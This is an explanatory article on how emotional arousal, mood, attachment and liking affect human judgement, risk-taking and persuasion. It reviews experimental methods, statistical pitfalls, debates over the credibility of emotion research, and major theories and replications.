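# How emotional arousal and attachment affect human judgement and susceptibility to persuasion

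## What are affect, arousal, attachment and liking, and how are their effects studied?

Feelings and relationships change what people believe, choose and agree to. A buyer in a good mood may overlook the rust on a used car, and a father may keep believing his son's story after the neighbours have stopped. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how large these effects are and when they occur. Their findings interest advertisers, negotiators and fraud investigators, and more recently people who worry that users of conversational AI could grow fond of a system and let it make decisions they should make themselves.

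Several everyday words have technical meanings in this research, and two studies that use the same word may have measured quite different things.

### Valence and arousal

Affect is the broadest of these terms and covers any pleasant or unpleasant feeling, from the small lift of hearing a favourite song in a shop to panic. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper on how psychologists label feelings, also uses the word to cover moods, emotions and plain pleasure or displeasure. Emotions and moods differ mostly in degree. An emotion, such as grief at a funeral, is intense, fairly brief and about something, while feeling low for a week is a mood.

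Two properties describe an affective state. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Emotional arousal is how far it activates a person, from calm to agitated, whatever its valence. A woman who has just won a raffle and a man who has just found a scratch along his new car are both in a state of high arousal, though she is delighted and he is furious. (In ordinary English "arousal" tends to mean sexual arousal, which here is only one case among many.)

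Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle with these two dimensions as its axes. Pleasure lies at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°, so excitement combines pleasure and activation in equal parts. Four common states fall one to each quarter:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **High arousal** | excitement | anger |
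| **Low arousal** | calm | sadness |

*Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* places excitement, calm and sadness in these positions, and *The Emotional Anatomy of the Wuhan Lockdown*, an analysis of Chinese social media posts, counts anger among the unpleasant high-arousal emotions. The scheme has wide support. Barrett and Russell (1999) noted in *The Structure of Current Affect* that the same two dimensions appear in people's reports of their own feelings, in the emotion words of many cultures and in ratings of facial expressions. It is less clear how valence and arousal relate from moment to moment. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues counted six proposed relations and judged the existing evidence insufficient to choose between them.

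Experiments on arousal need to separate it from pleasantness, the circle's other dimension. Suppose a researcher shows people an infuriating film and then finds them more gullible. She cannot conclude that arousal was the cause, because the film also made them feel worse. She needs a pleasantly excited group and a calm group for comparison. If excitement and anger have the same effect, arousal is the more likely cause. The two dimensions do not capture every difference between emotions. Fear and anger fall in the same quarter of the circle, but a frightened person usually wants to get away and an angry one wants to hit back.

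The label "positive affect" can also mislead. As *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains, some researchers rotate the axes by 45 degrees and use this label for the line that runs from excited to sluggish. Contented calm is at a right angle to that line, so it does not register on it. An effect of "positive affect" may therefore come as much from energy as from happiness.

A visceral state is a strong bodily drive or emotion, such as hunger, fear or sexual arousal. An emotion is integral to a decision when the thing being decided causes it, as when someone choosing whether to have an operation is afraid of surgery. It is incidental when it carries over from something unrelated, as when an argument at breakfast leaves someone in a bad mood that harms a job interview later that morning.

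### Attachment and liking

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond with a particular individual. People want to be near that individual, especially when frightened or ill, and are distressed when separated. For example, a toddler frightened by a barking dog runs to her mother and won't accept another kind adult instead. Adults form such bonds with partners, close friends and parents.

Psychologists call a person's usual way of relating to others in these bonds an attachment style, and they describe it with two scores, anxiety and avoidance. Someone high in attachment anxiety worries about abandonment and wants frequent reassurance. Someone high in attachment avoidance dislikes depending on others and keeps a distance. Psychologists call low scores on both security. Attachment style is a trait of the person, so someone high in attachment anxiety may still have no attachment to a particular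 person.

Liking is a favourable feeling towards someone. Unlike attachment, it can arise in minutes and needs no bond. A diner can like a waiter and never think of him again. Warmth is a friendly, caring manner in a communicator. It is a property of the message, and a reader may feel nothing in response to it. These distinctions limit what an experiment can establish. A researcher who rewrites a letter to sound kinder has changed its warmth, but she has to ask readers whether they like the writer more, and a ten-minute session is too short for attachment to form.

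### Belief, compliance, concession and reliance

"Influence" covers several outcomes as well. Persuasion is a change in belief or attitude produced by communication. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. Someone who gives a doorstep charity collector £5 to make him leave has complied, but may think less of the charity than before. A concession is giving up part of one's position in a negotiation or dispute, as when a seller who wanted £900 for a piano lowers the price to £800. Reliance is following a source's advice when making a decision. A driver who admires his navigation system but takes his own route is not relying on it. Ceding control to an AI goes further than reliance, and means letting it decide or continue when one has the right and the means to decide otherwise or stop it.

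Evidence for one of these effects is at most a hint about the others. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, older and younger adults judged emotional pleas, some of them from murderers who were lying, and could give money. The older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and people who trusted more also gave more to the liars. Yet both age groups gave the liars about the same amount, roughly $31. Measuring only belief would have wrongly suggested that the older adults in this sample would lose more money. The researchers suggest that something unmeasured offset the difference, perhaps better social support among the older adults or poorer financial knowledge among the younger ones.

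### Producing a feeling

To test whether a feeling affects a decision, researchers randomly assign people to groups, induce a different feeling in each group, and compare the groups' decisions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including temperament.

Researchers most often induce emotion with film clips. They compare the effects of a few minutes of comedy, bereavement or menace with those of a neutral film, such as one about fish. Clips are cheap and work online, which allowed one recent study to use them with about 7,000 people. In another method, participants write for a few minutes about an event from their own lives that made them angry or proud. This makes the feeling more personal, but the researcher no longer controls what it is about.

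Researchers can create a feeling by having people win or lose money in a rigged game. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review of research on mood, describes an experiment in which participants won or lost a fairly large sum in a wheel-of-fortune draw. Among less emotionally stable participants, winning raised happiness and made later rewards count for more in their choices, while losing had the opposite effect. In stress tasks, people typically give a speech or do mental arithmetic aloud in front of expressionless judges. To study attachment, researchers ask people to picture someone they turn to in trouble, or show them that person's photograph, and compare them with people who picture an acquaintance.

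After the induction, participants often make a decision unrelated to it. Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023), in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, put people into a mood and then offered them choices between a small reward with no drawbacks and a larger one that involved risk, delay or effort. Because the mood was incidental to the choices, any shift in them had to come from the mood carrying over.

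Ethics committees limit how strongly researchers can stir people's emotions. They generally require that participants consent, that they can leave when they like and that the researcher explains any deception afterwards. They would not let a researcher terrify people, ruin them through gambling, or court someone for months to test whether she can be persuaded to sign something. Feelings in the laboratory are therefore milder and shorter than those of someone being swindled over the telephone, and a small effect in the laboratory does not rule out a large one outside it. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to a childhood or a marriage. They study attachment by reminding people of close relationships, or by comparing people whose attachments already differ, though these people also differ in many other ways.

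### Measuring it

The simplest way to measure affect is to ask participants to rate how happy, angry or tense they feel, often from 0 to 10. These ratings are the only direct measure of valence, but they depend on participants' honesty and self-knowledge.

Bodily measures depend less on either. To measure skin conductance, researchers pass a tiny current between two electrodes on the hand. Sweat lets more current through, and the hand sweats more as activity rises in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort. Heart rate also tends to rise with arousal, though exercise and coffee raise it too. Neither measure distinguishes excitement from rage. Researchers can get a clue to valence by recording activity in the muscles that pull up the corners of the mouth and those that draw the brows together. Pupils widen with arousal, but also with surprise.

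Attachment questionnaires measure anxiety and avoidance by having people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I worry that people I love will leave me" and "I prefer not to show others how I feel". To measure a particular bond, researchers instead ask people whom they seek out when upset and how they feel when that person is away. Liking is usually measured with one or two ratings, sometimes along with a behavioural test, such as whether someone chooses the same partner again.

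A manipulation check measures whether the induction produced the intended feeling. If the check shows that the induction worked poorly, a missing effect is hard to interpret. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* contains the referees' reports on the first version of a later mood-and-choice paper by Heerema. That version claimed that happiness and sadness biased unrelated economic choices, while anger and fear did not. One referee pointed out that the anger induction had worked much less well than the others, so anger might have shown no effect only because participants were not very angry. The editor asked for either a new study of anger and fear with enough participants or the removal of the claims about them.

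The timing of the mood check is also a problem. In those experiments, people went through the induction, made their choice and only then rated their mood. Another referee observed that a person may feel happier because she has just chosen the larger sum. Asking about mood before the choice avoids this, but it tells participants that the study is about their feelings.

### Reading the numbers

A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. If 30% of calm people buy something and 36% of excited people do, the effect is 6 points. A correlation, from −1 to 1, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, but does not show whether either one causes the other. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

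By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that far from zero if there were no effect. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. A confidence interval from −2 to 3 points suggests that any effect is small, while one from −15 to 20 is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

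### Where the studies go wrong

Small samples leave results uncertain and can also make published effects look larger than they are. In an experiment with 20 people per group, the two averages must differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations to reach significance, a standard deviation being the usual spread between individuals. Most real effects in psychology are smaller than that. If journals publish mainly significant results, small studies tend to be published only when chance has exaggerated their effects, and later summaries of those studies will exaggerate the effects too. In a paper on highly cited emotion research, Cristea and colleagues (2021) list low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect) among the field's general problems, along with inflated effects and freedom in how to analyse the data. The mood experiments reviewed for Communications Psychology had 94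 participants across four studies.

Another weakness is that some studies use hypothetical choices. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* asked younger, middle-aged and older adults how likely they were to respond to five solicitations modelled on real pandemic products and swindles. No money changed hands. People may misjudge how they would respond to a real swindler, and the feeling under study is missing when they only imagine the situation.

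Participants also guess what the researcher hopes to find, and many respond accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. One of the referees raised this problem with inductions that consisted of reading a single sentence about an event. Such a short text might not stir an emotion, but readers can still tell from it which emotion to report. Measuring bodily responses such as sweating helps, because few people can produce them at will.

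Selective publication is the oldest complaint. *Bias detection*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, cites Sterling's 1959 count of articles in four psychology journals, which found that 286 of 294 had significant results. No field's hypotheses are right that often; researchers had not submitted their nonsignificant results, or editors had rejected them.

The last, less familiar weakness is using a manipulation check to exclude participants who did not react as intended. The researcher analyses only the people whom the exciting film excited and the people whom the calm film calmed. This looks like good practice because it seems pointless to study the effect of excitement on someone who was bored.

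In a hypothetical study, 400 people watch a film, half of them an exciting one and half a calm one, and are then offered a worthless gadget for sale. Arousal has no effect on buying. But half of each group are excitable by temperament, and excitable people buy the gadget 40% of the time whichever film they watched, compared with 20% for the others. Only the excitable people report excitement after the exciting film, and only the others report calm after the calm one. Comparing just the people who reported the feeling that matched their film would therefore give buying rates of 40% and 20%, which would make arousal appear to increase buying.

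| | Excitable people who buy | Other people who buy | Whole group | Those the researcher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting film | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Calm film | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The full groups buy at the same rate, as they should. Among the people who remain after the selection, the groups differ by 20 points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 32. The difference is clearly statistically significant, but the researcher has mistaken a difference in temperament for an effect of the film. The selection undid the balance created by random assignment, leaving excitable people in one group and placid people in the other. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

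Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all participants as assigned and reporting the manipulation check separately. If many people did not react, the true effect of excitement may be larger than the comparison suggests, and the study needs a stronger film. The same concern applies to any result based only on successful inductions, such as the fraud experiment by Kircanski and colleagues. The mood experiments above had a milder form of the problem. Their first version left the bodily responses to fear and anger out of the main analysis because they did not match what people said they felt, and it excluded participants by different rules in different studies. The editor asked for one set of rules throughout.

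### How credible is the published record?

Soto and Schimmack (2024), in *Credibility of results in emotion science*, tried to estimate how credible the field's published results are. They extracted 65,970 test results from two journals, *Cognition & Emotion* and *Emotion*, from their first issues to 2023, and analysed them using z-curve, a statistical method that Schimmack had helped to develop.

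Z-curve first converts each result into a z-score, which is the result's distance from zero in units of its own uncertainty. A score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value*, a 2026 review by other users of the method, explains that when effects are real and studies are powerful, scores well above 1.96 should outnumber those just above it. A large number of scores just above 1.96 suggests weak studies and many unpublished non-significant results. The method uses only the significant scores. It treats them as a mixture of seven kinds of study, with whole-number true scores from 0 to 6, finds the mixture that fits best, and uses it to estimate the non-significant results that the studies should have produced.

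| Estimate (95% confidence interval) | *Cognition & Emotion* | *Emotion* |
|---|---|---|
| Observed discovery rate: share of published results that are significant | 71% (70–71) | 70% (70–70) |
| Expected discovery rate: share that should be, had everything appeared | 30% (14–53) | 31% (15–53) |
| Expected replication rate: share of significant results that would be so again in an exact repeat | 66% (59–73) | 65% (59–71) |
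| False discovery risk: largest likely share of significant results with no effect behind them | 12% (5–32) | 12% (5–30) |

The gap between the top two rows is a sign of selective publication. The bottom row is calculated from the second. If 300 of 1,000 tests are significant, the share of false results is highest when every real effect is detected and chance produces the rest. In that case, about 737 of the tests are of effects that don't exist, and 5% of those, or 37, are significant by chance. The other 263 significant results are real, so at most about 12% of the 300 are false.

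Soto and Schimmack took this as fairly good news. Earlier work with the same method had put the expected discovery rate for social psychology at 19% and the false discovery risk at 22%. Soto and Schimmack consider the replication rate of about 65% optimistic, because nobody can repeat a study exactly, and expect roughly half of the published results to replicate. When a replication fails, low power is a more likely reason than a false original result. The trends are also favourable, as samples have grown and the gap between observed and expected discovery rates has narrowed, though it has not closed. They advise distrusting p-values between .01 and .05. At a threshold of .01, about half of published test results would still be significant, compared with about 70% at .05, and the false discovery risk would stay under 5% in most years. However, they expect many of the published effect sizes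 to be too large.

The software could not distinguish an article's central test from incidental ones. In a manual check of 241 articles from 2010 and 2020, 94% of the central tests were significant, while the other estimates were close to those from the full set. Selection seems to be strongest for tests of an article's main claim.

Pek, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What does a Z-curve analysis tell us?*, advised against using z-curve at all. They reviewed 278 applications of the method in 37 articles. In nearly half, it was unclear whether the p-values came from central findings, and 69% may have violated the assumption that results are independent. In their simulations, the estimates could be biased and did not reliably converge on the right value as data accumulated. They also doubted that the expected discovery rate is very informative about credibility, since it mixes the size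 of effects with the power of designs. They prefer traditional meta-analysis, which pools the effect sizes of studies on one question.

In *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve*, Schimmack and Soto (2026) conceded that z-curve overestimates the expected discovery rate if researchers suppress significant results because the effects look small. They know of little evidence that researchers do this, and they add that it would bias traditional meta-analysis in the same way. To address concerns about the independence of results, they had also fitted the model to one randomly drawn result per article and obtained very similar figures. They also note that the number of published z-scores drops sharply just below 1.96, which is visible without any model.

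The reply supports the existence of selection more strongly than the precise figures. Both sides accept a bias that would make the true discovery rate lower than 30%, and the literature therefore less sound than Soto and Schimmack found. But the interval around that 30% runs from 14% to 53%, and there are independent reasons to doubt such intervals. The statistician Erik van Zwet (2026), in *concerns about the z curve method*, simulated 100 collections of 100 studies, a quarter of them with no effect and the rest with strong ones. The 95% interval for the expected discovery rate contained the true value only 65 times. František Bartoš, who developed the current version of z-curve with Schimmack, broadly accepted the simulation but replied that the intervals come close to their stated accuracy with 1,000 studies. Schimmack called the scenario unrealistic. The emotion analysis drew on more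 than 1,900 articles per journal, so its collections were not small. But in *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), van Zwet also asks the method's developers to state where it stops working, and that request applies to large collections too. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) acknowledges systematic bias in the expected discovery rate in some situations.

An average over two journals is weak evidence about any one topic. *Z-Curve Works Just Fine* (2026), a post on Schimmack's own blog, applied the method to awe research and found that it was somewhat more credible than emotion research in general. Results with z-scores between 4 and 6 had an estimated 92% chance of replicating. The review of bodily feedback and motivation reached the opposite conclusion about its own field.

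## How do feelings enter into judgement?

Most of the research draws on four accounts of how feelings change judgements. The affect heuristic and the somatic marker hypothesis are mainly about integral feelings, and both treat these feelings as useful. The feelings-as-information account and the appraisal-tendency framework led to many of the experiments on incidental feelings, which carry over from something unrelated. The evidence for this carry-over has weakened as studies have grown larger.

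### The affect heuristic

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and his colleagues proposed that people often replace "How dangerous is this, and how useful?" with "How do I feel about it?" Someone who hears the words "nuclear power" may think of a mushroom cloud or a clean skyline, and each image brings a faint pleasant or unpleasant feeling. These feelings combine into an overall impression, which the person uses to judge both the risk and the benefit instead of working them out.

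The account predicts that her judgements of risk and benefit will move in opposite directions. Risk and benefit often go together, as with strong medicines and high-yield investments. But a person who consults only a general feeling will rate what she likes as useful and safe, and what she dislikes as useless and dangerous. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this in 2000 by telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read that its benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of its risks. In another experiment, the opposition between the two ratings grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, which is what we would expect if feeling stands in for slower analysis. The first result could also come from reasoning rather than feeling, since a reader might infer that engineers take more care over a technology that everyone depends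 on.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio began by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Many had kept their intelligence and memory and could discuss a decision sensibly, yet made ruinous choices about money and work. They also reacted weakly to things that upset other people.

Damasio proposed that healthy people learn from bad outcomes partly through the body. A heavy loss makes the heart race and the stomach tighten, and the brain stores a link between that state and the option that led to it. When the option comes up again, the brain recreates some of the state. This somatic (bodily) marker steers the person away from the option before they finish comparing it with the others.

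Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players turn over cards from four decks. Each card in the two bad decks pays $100, but the penalties total $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Each card in the two good decks pays only $50, but the penalties total $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. The hypothesis predicts that people without markers will keep choosing the bad decks. The group found that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to reach for one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The patients did not sweat in anticipation and kept losing money.

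The main criticism is that the healthy players may have known which decks were better. When Maia and McClelland repeated the task in 2004 and asked much more specific questions about each deck as the game went on, players who chose well could nearly always identify the better decks. If people know this early, the sweating may result from their knowledge and contribute nothing to the choice. Fellows and Farah pointed out in 2005 that the bad decks begin with large wins, so every player first learns to like them and then has to unlearn that preference. When they moved the heavy losses to the start, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble may therefore lie in changing a learned preference, whether or not bodily signals help with that.

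### Feelings as information

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe their account of how people use feelings that have nothing to do with what they are judging. On this account, a person asked to evaluate something implicitly asks herself how she feels about it. She takes her current feeling for a reaction to it, because whatever comes to mind while she is thinking about something seems relevant to it. She stops using the feeling only when something makes her doubt that it is relevant.

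When Schwarz and Clore began their work, the leading explanation of mood effects was memory. A sad person asked about her life recalls more sad events, and so thinks worse of it. Schwarz and Clore proposed that she treats the sadness itself as information about her life. Both theories predict that sad people will report less satisfaction with their lives, but they differ when a sad person can attribute her mood to something unrelated to how her life is going. If memory explains the effect, the sad events are still in her mind and her answer should not change. Schwarz and Clore predicted that she would discount the feeling and that her rating would recover.

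The first experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) involved 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told a third group nothing about it. The students heard some piano notes, which they were to recognise after a 25-minute wait. During the wait, they described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, then answered questions about how satisfied they were with their lives.

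The sad students' answers depended on what they believed about the room. Those who could blame it for their mood discounted the feeling, and those who expected it to cheer them up gave their sadness more weight. This counts against the memory account, because all the sad students had just spent a long time recalling a sad event. Beliefs about the room didn't affect the happy students' answers in this way. Schwarz and Clore had expected roughly this, reasoning that people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones.

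The account also predicts that moods affect unrelated judgements more easily than emotions do. An angry man usually knows what he is angry about, so he is less likely to mistake his anger for a reaction to something else. Schwarz and Clore suggest that his anger may affect such judgements most after it has faded into irritability with no obvious cause.

A good mood does not raise every rating, because a feeling's effect also depends on the question. Leonard Martin and his colleagues found that when happy people rated how well a sad story had made them sad, they judged it a failure. Martin took this to mean that people can treat a good mood as a sign that something is bad. Schwarz and Clore reply that readers still took the feeling as a sign that the story was enjoyable, which is a flaw in a story meant to sadden.

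### The weather study and its replications

Schwarz and Clore thought their laboratory procedure rather artificial, so they devised a more natural test. An interviewer telephoned students at the University of Illinois, pretending to call from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. She called either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or several days into a later spell of rain. She did not mention the weather to one group, first asked a second group, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told a third that the study was about weather and mood.

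In a study by Schwarz and Clore (1983), an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. When she did not mention the weather, their ratings averaged 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2015). When she first drew attention to the weather, the difference disappeared because the rainy-day ratings were higher. The study became one of the most cited in social psychology.

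The study had 84 respondents in six conditions, or about 14 in each. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) calculated from the published statistics that the students' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.69 points. With that spread, two groups of 14 have to differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could only have detected a huge effect. It reported an effect of 1.7 points. Simonsohn compares this with the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale.

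Much larger datasets do not show such an effect. Feddersen and his co-authors matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey, and Simonsohn describes the effect of sunshine in that data as basically zero. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) used a representative sample of more than a million Americans interviewed over five years and found that most aspects of the day's weather were unrelated to life satisfaction.

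Simonsohn considered three reasons the surveys might have missed a real effect. First, they covered ordinary days, while Schwarz and Clore had picked days on which the weather should matter most. But the rainy days that lowered the 1983 ratings came well into a rainy spell and resembled the days before them, and Lucas and Lawless found no larger effect on days with unusual weather. Second, people in the Australian survey had already answered many other questions and might have attributed their mood to one of those. But the Illinois students had been up for hours before they were called and had presumably made many other judgements too. Third, a varied national sample might give noisier answers than a group of students, but the Australian answers varied less than the students' did.

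Schwarz made a different objection to Simonsohn, pointing out that the 1983 study was about misattributing mood and that the surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could be right even if the weather result is wrong. But if rain does not lower life satisfaction, there is no effect for a remark about the weather to correct, and the only evidence for misattribution left from 1983 is an experiment with 61 students in a basement.

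Weather can affect how people feel. The review *How weather conditions affect well-being* describes an analysis of more than 1.8 million Gallup interviews in which people reported less joy and more stress and tiredness when the temperature rose above 21°C. But this doesn't show that people mistake the heat's effect for a fact about their lives, because a hot, tired person who reports feeling worse is describing that effect correctly.

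### Why fear and anger should have opposite effects

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework distinguishes between unpleasant emotions, whereas the simplest version of feelings as information implies that they all make the world look worse. An appraisal is a quick evaluation of, for example, how certain a situation is or how much control one has over it. Each emotion involves a characteristic set of appraisals, and according to the framework, people go on applying them to the next thing they consider.

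Suppose thieves have broken into several houses on a street. One resident is frightened. She does not know whose house is next and feels that nothing she does will help. Her neighbour is furious. He is sure who is to blame and confident that he can deal with them. That evening, a friend invites each of them to invest in a restaurant. If these feelings persist, her sense of uncertainty and helplessness will make the restaurant look likely to fail, while his sense of certainty and control will make it look safe. Both emotions are unpleasant, so valence alone cannot explain why she declines and he invests.

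Lerner and Keltner reported this pattern in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, and angry people did the reverse. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, as the theory predicts, since happiness also involves certainty and control. Lerner and Keltner found the same difference whether they measured people's usual fear and anger or induced the emotions. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites a gambling experiment with real stakes in which angry participants took more risks than fearful ones.

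Only part of this has replicated. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans. It was a registered report, for which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. The framework correctly predicted how optimistic people were about risks in general, about good events and about ambiguous ones. Its predictions failed for bad events and for preferences between safer and riskier options. They also failed for hope, a pleasant emotion that involves little certainty or control, which the replication tested as well. The experiments concerned dispositional emotion, as a referee's summary makes clear in Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, the editorial recommendation for the replication. They compared people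 who are generally fearful or angry, so they could not test whether making someone angry changes what she does.

### What the pooled studies found

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), the largest synthesis on fear, combined 136 effect sizes from 68 separate samples, with 9,544 participants in total. Some studies induced fear and others measured how anxious people were. Participants either made a risky choice, such as between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20, or estimated how likely or how bad some risk was. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22.

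Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The square of 0.219 is 0.048, so fear accounts for about 5% of the differences in caution between people. An effect of this size can still matter in practice. If half of a crowd were afraid and half of the crowd accepted a gamble, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that 39% of the frightened people accepted it, compared with 61% of the others.

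Results also differ widely between kinds of study. The figures below are simple averages, while the overall average of 0.22 comes from a weighted model.

| Results in the meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Average correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that induced fear | 52 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Of these, experiments using video clips | 6 | 0.08 | under 1% |
| Measured anxiety, non-clinical samples | 65 | 0.16 | 3% |
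| Measured anxiety, clinical samples | 19 | 0.33 | 11% |

Individual results ranged from −0.52, where fear went with much more risk-taking, to 0.84. The studies differed far more than they would have by chance. The statistic that measures their disagreement was 1,211, when chance alone would have produced about 135. Wake and her co-authors could explain little of this variation. Effects on risk-taking were no larger in the studies whose groups differed most in reported fear. The kind of risk may matter. In an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, frightened people avoided gambles but became more willing to take a chance when the outcome depended on another person's cooperation.

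Two later reviews cover other emotions. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments and found that effects differed between emotions, partly as Lerner and Keltner predict. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) pooled 114 effect sizes from 26 articles on financial choices only. Fear made people slightly more cautious, while happiness, sadness and anger had no effect on average. For choices about money, the pooled experiments therefore give some support to the predicted effect of fear, but not to that of anger.

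Research on helping is similarly uneven. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of how unrelated emotions affect helping, starts from inconsistent results across studies. Fan and Cheng's *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (2026) looked at sadness alone, pooling 41 studies from almost 50 years, with 10,173 participants. Sadder people helped slightly more. The correlation was 0.13 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18), so sadness accounts for less than 2% of the differences in helping.

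### The 7,000-person experiment

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2026, was a much larger test. The researchers recruited 7,000 people through the online platform Prolific and specified their analysis in detail beforehand. Participants in five conditions watched a film clip meant to produce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. Each condition used two clips so that the results would not depend on one film. After watching, participants made risky choices that affected their pay. A control group made the choices without seeing a clip, and another group only watched the clips and rated their feelings.

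The clips had large effects on the emotions they targeted. Risk-taking did not differ detectably between the pleasant and unpleasant conditions, or between the emotional groups and the control group.

This null result is more informative than an ordinary one because the study was large. If the participants were divided evenly, each of the seven groups had about 1,000 people. The earlier meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.08 for fear clips, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Comparing two groups of 1,000 gives about a 95% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual significance threshold, and would almost certainly detect the larger average effect for induced fear in general.

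The people who made the risky choices did not have to rate their feelings, which avoids the usual problems with mood checks. But this means we don't know how strongly they felt when they chose, or whether the feeling had begun to fade. The study is also a weak test of the contrast between fear and anger, because the only condition with anger mixed it with sadness and disgust. Finally, opposite effects in different people could have produced an average of zero.

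### Can both be right?

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the figure of 0.22 includes patients with anxiety disorders, whose results were about twice as strong as those from experiments. Researchers did not assign these patients to be anxious, so they may avoid gambles because of their anxiety, or because years of illness have left them with less money and less tolerance for another setback. It is fairer to compare the new study with the earlier video experiments, which averaged only 0.08 across three samples.

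Even measured anxiety may matter less than the meta-analysis suggests. In the conference poster *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024) combined ten samples in which people had filled in a standard questionnaire about their willingness to take various kinds of risk. Anxious people were less willing, but the correlation was only 0.04 overall, rising to 0.15 for social risks. Wake and her co-authors' five effect sizes from the same questionnaire averaged 0.22.

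Selective publication probably accounts for some of the rest. Wake's group thought it was limited. They calculated that 10,264 unpublished null results would be needed to make the average non-significant, and they found that the significant results clustered at very low p-values, which is a sign of real effects. But both checks test only whether there is any effect. Neither estimates how much missing studies have inflated the average, and the z-curve analysis of the emotion journals gives reason to expect inflation. The group's view has some support, since 56 of the 136 results were not significant, so journals had not rejected every null finding.

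Whether real money was at stake does not explain the conflict. In the meta-analysis, fear had a stronger effect on choices with tangible rewards (0.31) than on choices without them (0.14), the opposite of what we would expect if payment made people set their moods aside. The 2022 review found that financial consequences made no difference.

A better defence of feelings-as-information theory is that people who have just watched a frightening film know why they are frightened, so under the theory they should discount the feeling. But most earlier experiments used equally obvious methods, and many of them reported effects. Asking people about their emotions just before the risk task also did not reduce the effect of fear in Wake's data.

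Carry-over may also occur in narrower circumstances. In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters et al. (2025) found it with both kinds of material they tried. The effect was stronger with the more naturalistic material and when the odds were ambiguous, but it appeared only in men, and they doubted some of the links others had drawn between particular emotions and risk. *Chasing emotional losses* found that people who felt worse took more risks, perhaps hoping a big win would cheer them up. This is the reverse of the usual finding for fear, but the study correlated risk-taking with self-reported feelings, which does not establish that the feelings caused it. Until others replicate these results in large samples, the 7,000-person study is the best single source on how a film-induced mood affects an unrelated gamble, and it found very little effect.

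That conclusion does not extend to feelings about the decision itself. Wake and her co-authors deliberately excluded studies of those feelings, and the film experiment did not involve them either. A man who is afraid of losing his savings has a reason not to gamble them, and he cannot dismiss the fear as a leftover from something else. We also cannot learn much from the film clips about extreme bodily states, such as severe hunger or terror.

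### When feelings improve judgement

Feelings can change a judgement without making it worse. Fear made people somewhat more cautious in the pooled studies, and whether that helped them depends on the risk. A walker who sees loose rock above a path, feels afraid and turns back has responded to a real danger, perhaps before she could say what was wrong. If she turns back from a safe path because a horror film the night before left her afraid, she has misjudged the risk.

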